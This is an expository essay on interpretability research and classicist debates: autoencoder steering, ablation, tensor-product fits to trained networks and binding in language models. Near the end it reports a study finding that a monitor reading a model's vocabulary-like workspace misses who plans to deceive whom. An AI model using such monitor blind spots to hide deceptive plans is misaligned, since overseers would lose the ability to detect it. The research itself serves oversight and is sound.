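The experimenter must choose the right direction as well as the right readout. Subtracting (2, 0) would also bring the readout for red to zero, but it would remove square too. Autoencoders accordingly have one set of weights that detects a feature and another that gives the direction the feature adds to the sum. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the second set as the feature, because the detecting weights may also reflect other signals that the detector has to cancel.

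Sparse autoencoders did poorly in early comparisons of steering methods. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a method makes a language model include a concept, such as baseball, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, and prompting the model to mention the concept worked best.

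Part of the problem was that the features had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" only if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They tried 20 steering strengths for each feature and used the best one. For several of the sites, the features then steered the model about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the features came close to it on the rating for the concept alone.

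Jørgensen and Hansen checked how much their procedure depended on a filter that kept only features with some measurable effect on the model's output. Removing the filter lowered performance only modestly, so features chosen because they were active in the right texts usually also produced the right texts. They call this surprising, since a correlation doesn't guarantee an effect. The pattern does not hold for features in general. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that mainly track the input from those that affect the output, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that features trained to reconstruct activity need not be useful for steering.

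Successful steering shows that pushing the vector along a direction is enough to produce text about baseball, but not that the model relies on this direction when it writes about baseball without intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. Ablation is better evidence of reliance, but the results are mixed. In one experiment that Kantamneni and colleagues cite, where labelled examples were scarce, ablating autoencoder features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns. In another, fixing the strengths of features related to biological weapons was less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget what it knew about them. Kantamneni and colleagues add that the successes each concern a single example, and that some had weaker comparisons than others.

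Circuit tracing applies the algebra of separable contributions to a whole network, to map which features in one layer drive which features in later layers. In the simplest case, the strength of a link from feature i to a later feature with readout weights w is aᵢ(w · vᵢ), the same term as before. The map has the same limit, because a different dictionary would give different links with the same totals. A method can reduce this freedom by choosing features partly for their later effects, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning* does by training the features of one layer to predict those of the next. But only an intervention can show that a link is causal and not just one way of dividing the total. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one such success, in which circuits of autoencoder features helped researchers find and remove a bias in classifiers.

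One can also intervene on the later weights, as Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did in *Break It Down*. They trained image models to find the odd one out among four pictures of two shapes. In three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They then searched for a small set of weights that could detect whether one shape was inside the other but not whether they touched. If the model handled the two conditions separately, deleting those weights should damage its judgement of "inside" and largely spare "touching". If it had learned only the combination, both should suffer equally. They found substantial evidence of separate subnetworks in many models, including a language model tested on grammatical agreement, though most models did not separate the two conditions perfectly. This shows that networks can process conditions separately, but not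 that the activity vector is a sum with one term for each condition, because the experiment removed weights and not features.

The effects of features may also depend on one another, as one would expect when units have thresholds. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy when it occurs with "birthday" and anxiety when it occurs with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an extra component to capture such combinations in OpenLLaMA 3B, a small language model, and changed the strength of one of the component's features. The effect on the model's word choices depended jointly on how formal and how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because the feature was the most responsive of 7,500 and the effect was very small. But even without this result, contributions that are separable at the input to a unit need not be separable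 in the model's output.

### Whether only the whole vector is a cause

A classicist can accept all these results and still deny that features cause anything. On this view, the whole vector is the cause, and "red at strength 1" is only a convenient description of it. Ablating red changed both activity values, from (2, 0) to (1, −1), so the experimenter replaced one whole state with another. Fodor made a similar complaint about Smolensky's "acausal" explanation.

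But a cause usually has its effects because of only some of its properties. A coin works a vending machine because of its weight and size, not its date. A unit with weights (½, ½) responds identically to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (7, −5), because the readout for red is 1 in each case. In a network with 8,000 units, a vector can vary in 8,000 independent directions, and any one unit in the next layer is sensitive to only one of them. The whole vector did cause the unit's response, but saying so leaves out which property of the vector mattered. Where a unit's weights match the readout for red, that property is the strength of red.

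Symbols in an ordinary computer also act through physical states. A common code stores the letter P as 01010000, which a memory chip holds as a pattern of high and low charges in eight cells. The processor responds to the charges, and the letter adds no physical effect of its own. On Aydede's account, the charges count as a P because the machine's design makes them relevant to its processing. Classicists still say that the symbol has effects, because the charges realise it. They therefore can't deny features a causal role merely because the physical causes are activity values.

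The classicist's better reply is that the letter has eight identifiable cells of its own, which can stay the same while the rest of the memory changes. Nothing in (2, 0) belongs to red in this way. This is a real difference in parts, but it is doubtful that only parts can have effects. FM stereo radio uses almost the same code as the two-unit network. The station transmits the sum of the left and right channels as one signal and their difference as another, so no portion of the broadcast belongs to the left channel alone. A stereo receiver still recovers the left channel by adding the two signals and halving the result, which is the readout (½, ½), and what the left loudspeaker plays therefore depends on what the left microphone picked up.

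A classicist could answer that the left channel is recreated on the wire to the loudspeaker and has its effect only from there. Many networks may be similar, with a unit that takes on the value of the readout before any further computation. The construction by Hänni and colleagues has no such unit, yet its output still depends on whether the vectors for red and square went into the sum.

The premise that what does not occur cannot cause anything therefore still holds, but it doesn't support Fodor and McLaughlin's conclusion. If a readout of 1 counts as an occurrence of red, then red occurs in the sum. Even if it doesn't, the network is still in a state with that readout, and this state can have effects that depend on whether red is present. In both cases, a process can respond to red without a separate token of it, as long as later weights select its direction. The steering and ablation results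 suggest that language models meet this condition for some of the features that autoencoders find, but give no reason to assume it for the rest.

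## Whether a sum can represent order and repetition

Even if every feature in a sum counts as a token and has its own effect on later units, the sum doesn't record order as a sentence does, because vectors add up to the same result in any order. With the vectors used earlier, where John is (2, 1), loves is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, 3), "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both add up to (4, 5). Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas give another example in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Adding a vector for a duck to a vector for a capybara can represent a scene with both animals in it, but the sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck.

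Repetition causes a related problem. "John loves John" has two tokens of one name, but adding John's vector a second time only doubles its strength. If every word were added at strength 1, a readout of 2 would show that John had been added twice. But a network may also use strength to represent something like the intensity of a colour, and then a readout of 2 needn't mean two of anything. If a feature occurs whenever its readout passes ½, the sum has only one occurrence of John, since a network can't be in the same state twice at once. Even an exact count of each word would not distinguish "John loves John and Mary hates Mary" from "John loves Mary and Mary hates John", because both use the same words the same number of times.

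Sorting a list of letters alphabetically doesn't require knowing their original order. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on this task and found that a sum of letter vectors without positions approximated the networks' internal vectors well. The same kind of sum was a poor approximation when the task was to copy or reverse the list.

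### Matrices, tensors and references

Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed remedies into three families, which use matrices, tensors, and references between the vectors for different words.

The simplest way to make a sum represent order is to multiply each vector by a matrix that depends on its position. The sum Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices, then represents x followed by y. Suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), A leaves a vector unchanged, and B swaps its two entries. John followed by Mary is then (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2), and Mary followed by John is (1, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 5). In a space with many dimensions, A and B can be random rotations. For a feature v, Av and Bv are then nearly orthogonal, so separate dot products can show whether v is in the first position or the second. This adds interference, because the network has to keep twice as many directions apart,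 and longer lists need even more.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do something similar. Their attention layers multiply information from one word's vector by a matrix as they copy it into another's. The analogy is inexact because these matrices aren't guaranteed to keep the copied features separate from the ones already there.

Tensor products also mark position by multiplication, but they multiply each filler by a role vector. For any fixed role, this is the same as multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix, so this family is closely related to the first. Binding two vectors of n entries takes n × n units, so many later schemes compress the product back to n. If each of two items can have any of a thousand features, there are a million possible bound pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas worry that many of these pairs would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to discover.

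The remaining family leaves each item in its own vector and adds a reference to another item. The reference can be a pointer, which gives the other item's position, or an identifier that both items share. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported evidence of identifiers in language models in 2023. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe the finding, one matrix extracts an identifier from each word's vector, and the model treats two words as bound if their identifiers nearly match. The identifiers don't have to mean anything and may differ arbitrarily from one text to the next, in which case a search for meaningful features could miss them.

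### One name in two roles

Binding lets a network tell the two sentences about John and Mary apart, but it is less clear that it gives them a constituent in common. In the tensor product scheme, the sum contains John's vector only after multiplication by a role. John as subject is (2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0), and John as object is (2, −2, 0, 1, −1, 0). The dot product of two such bindings is

(f ⊗ r₁) · (f ⊗ r₂) = (f · f)(r₁ · r₂).

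If the roles are orthogonal, the last factor is 0, so the whole product is 0. In the example, the product is 4 − 4 + 1 − 1 = 0. The directions for John as subject and John as object are therefore orthogonal, like those for red and square in the two-unit code, and neither can be used to detect John in the other role.

Random matrices have almost the same effect. Wattenberg and Viégas call the resulting vectors for one concept "echo" features and expect a sparse autoencoder to list them as separate features. Echoes could also mislead someone who tries to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a word's vector has one direction for its own toxicity and another for the toxicity of the word before it. A probe trained on the vectors of final words that are themselves harmless might find only the second direction, and removing that direction would leave the first in place.

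A classicist would say that the two sentences share the word "John" but the two sums share only the verb. If John-as-subject and John-as-object are unrelated symbols, being able to think one thought has no connection with being able to think the other.

A defender of role-relative readout would reply that unbinding chooses a role and then checks the filler, just as a reader has to choose a place on the page before checking the shape there. The weights given earlier for detecting John also factor into a filler part and a role part: (0.6, −0.2) ⊗ (½, ½, 0) for the subject and (0.6, −0.2) ⊗ (½, −½, 0) for the object. The filler part, which distinguishes John from Mary, is the same in both.

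Despite the orthogonality, adding the two sets of weights gives a single readout for John in either role, (0.6, 0, 0, −0.2, 0, 0).

| Sentence | Plain sum of words | John as subject | John as object | John in either role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | (4, 5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| John loves John | (5, 3) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The combined readout counts the Johns correctly but doesn't distinguish their roles, so it has the same weakness as a plain sum. It would also have to grow with every new role. To represent who loves whom, a network must use the role-specific readouts.

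The defender's reply works for Smolensky's scheme because the modeller builds the bindings from shared filler vectors. A trained network might instead have learned an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role, in which case the classicist's complaint would be correct.

### Looking for shared factors

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for fillers shared across roles in three language models and three models that turn sentences into single vectors. Their sentences had the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted a tensor product to each model's vectors, then used it to construct readouts for the subject and the object, using the same filler vectors for both and changing only the role. These readouts were largely as accurate as ones trained separately for each role, as one would expect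 if the models represent a linguist in much the same way as subject and as object.

A board game is a more demanding case of repetition because the same few fillers occupy dozens of roles at once. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello written as lists of moves. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a piece belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent. Earlier researchers had read the board from the model's activity with 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe that has one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a map from the model's activity to a matrix that binds them. The probe read the board with 99 per cent accuracy and about 58 per cent as many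 parameters.

The probe's accuracy alone does not show that OthelloGPT's directions have shared factors. When Lee and colleagues made artificial activity in which each of the 192 combinations had its own random vector, the same kind of probe also reached 99 per cent. The geometry of the learned square vectors is better evidence. About 60 per cent of a square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to neighbouring squares on the board, far more than with the artificial activity. Changing the model's activity along the probe's directions also changed its predicted legal moves almost exactly as the rules of Othello require. However, Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product.

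### Tensor products fitted to trained networks

McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky began fitting tensor products to trained networks in a 2018 paper that appeared at a conference in 2019. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and models that turn sentences into vectors. In the talk *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (2025) presented similar fits for several kinds of network that turn a list of numbers into words, keeping or reversing the order. McCoy called a tensor product "Both a vector and a symbolic structure!" Fodor and McLaughlin would have answered that it only represents the structure.

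The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues, again including Smolensky, is much larger. In the simplest experiment, a network learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. Its first half turned the list into a single vector, and its second half wrote the reversed list from that vector. The researchers then fitted a tensor product to these vectors by learning one vector for each letter, one for each position, and a linear transformation of the sum. Finally, they replaced the real vector with the fitted one and counted how often the second half of the network wrote the whole reversed list correctly.

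When positions were counted from both ends of the list, the output was correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten reruns. Across four kinds of network and three tasks, the lowest average was 97.3 per cent. The lists could repeat letters, and nearly half of all possible six-letter lists do, so scores this high require the fitted vectors to represent repetition as well as order.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the vector at the full stop in seven language models, since this vector can carry information about the whole preceding sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the vector. The network made no errors on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with either the real or the fitted vectors. On more complex sentences, it was more accurate with the fitted vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 71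 per cent with the real vectors and 96 per cent with the fitted ones.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model realises a symbolic structure only approximately and that their fit supplies the exact version. They call this view "limitivism" and place it between eliminating symbols from theories of the mind and treating networks as mere implementations of symbol systems. The higher score is consistent with this view, but the fit could also have made the sentence easier to reconstruct by removing irrelevant variation from some other kind of code.

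The reconstruction experiment shows only what a separate network can extract, so McCoy and colleagues also tested whether GPT-OSS itself could use the fitted vectors. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, and in every layer replaced its vectors for the variable part of the input with the fitted ones. With the best choice of roles, its accuracy fell by no more than about 2.4 percentage points on any task.

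They then edited single constituents by subtracting one bound pair and adding another. For example, they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and in 98 per cent of such cases the model answered as if the adjective had originally described the subject. Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Each edit changed every number in the vectors it applied to, so no group of units held the constituent on its own. This is strong evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process cannot respond to the components of a sum. It does not show that the components are classical constituents under the definition that requires a fixed pattern on certain units.

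A fit could succeed by learning, in effect, an unrelated vector for every pair of filler and role, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the fits with some pairs left out, such as the letter C in third position. If the network's own vectors for the pairs were unrelated, the fit could not predict the missing ones. For a list with three missing pairs, it could do no better than place the three leftover letters at random, which is right one time in six. The fits did much better than this for nearly all the small networks, for all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. In these cases, a word's vector in one role is largely predictable from its vectors in other roles, as the defence of role-relative readout requires.

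The fits do not show which remedy the networks use, because a tensor product fitted with a free linear transformation can reproduce any scheme that multiplies each filler by a matrix for its position. McCoy and colleagues' evidence is about the form of the finished vectors, and they do not claim that the networks compute tensor products.

A larger gap concerns systematicity. The researchers withheld pairs from the fit, but the networks may have seen those pairs in their own training. Other experiments have shown that a network can fail on pairs absent from its training. In one that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for combinations it has seen, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about the ability to form new ones.

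In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks still lack this ability. They retested a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 to infer the rules of small invented languages from examples. In one of these languages, one word meant that the preceding symbols should appear twice, and another that they should appear three times. The network often confused the two words and answered only 41 per cent of the questions about that language correctly. This shows that training a network for systematic behaviour doesn't guarantee it, but it is weak evidence about language models because it is the worst result from one specially trained network. GPT-OSS, a language model, turned active sentences with nested clauses into passive ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

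### Separate vectors for separate words

A transformer splits its text into words or parts of words, here called input tokens, and keeps a separate vector for each of them in every layer. For "John loves John", it has one vector at the position of the first "John" and another at the position of the second. These vectors are literal parts of the layer's total state, so the layer can represent the name twice without doubling the strength of the name's feature in a single vector.

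The arrangement resembles the separate pools of units in NETtalk, except that the number of vectors grows with the text. A classicist could regard it as an ordinary symbolic memory implemented on a network. Someone who defends non-classical constituents would have to look inside each vector, or at how the vectors interact.

Separate positions don't by themselves specify who does what. "Mary is loved by John" puts Mary first, but John is the one who loves. The vectors at different positions also don't stay independent. When McCoy and colleagues fitted GPT-OSS on the assumption that each vector encodes only its own input token, the results were worse on all six tasks than when they assumed each vector also encodes earlier tokens. The vector for a later word is therefore probably a sum of several bound items.

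In the editing experiments, changing the vectors at a word's own position was almost enough to replace it with another word. To move a word into a different role, McCoy and colleagues usually had to edit the vectors at other positions too, and success dropped substantially when they didn't. This suggests that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity fairly local but spreads information about structure over many vectors. The representation has literal parts, but much of the information about how they relate is in sums.

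### How language models retrieve bound items

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" must be able to answer "Who loves pie?" Feng and Steinhardt's early experiments on this ability used only two or three groups of related items, and several studies concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

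They ran a model on two texts and copied the vector at the end of one into the other. For example, the receiving text might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. If the copied vector refers to a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the receiving text. If it refers to Ann, the model should answer "ale", what Ann loves in the receiving text. If it points directly to the answer from the other text, the model should answer "pie".

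The language models used all three methods. In lists of twenty groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were items close to the position the copied vector indicated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods in one model of retrieval, which agreed with the language models' predictions 95 per cent of the time.

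Ordinary computers also retrieve items by pointer, and here the retrieved items have their own vectors. But an address in a computer selects one memory cell, whereas these references to position blur in long lists. The experiments also used different names and objects throughout each list, so they provide little evidence about repetition, where looking up "Ann" might give two answers.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor could distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model" by reading the model's verbalizable workspace. This part of the model's activity is a sparse sum of directions, each of which stands for one item in the model's vocabulary. They tested this with sentences that put the same person in the role of agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on), varying word order and grammatical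 construction so that neither could reveal the role.

In three language models, a linear probe recovered the role almost perfectly from the full activity vector. Its accuracy on the sparse sum was close to chance, and lower than on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the ten most active vocabulary directions specifically harmed binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not in the other two models. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor of this kind would miss role assignments that the model represents.

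A sparse sum can represent roles if its dictionary has features for words in particular roles. The dictionary that failed had a direction for "doctor" but none for the doctor as agent, so no term in its sums marked a role. Zhang and McCoy built autoencoder dictionaries whose features each paired a word with a role, and sums of these features explained on average 96 per cent of the variance in the activity of their six models. Their sentences all had the same simple form, with three roles. A dictionary of this kind for ordinary language would need a separate entry for every word in every role it can occupy.
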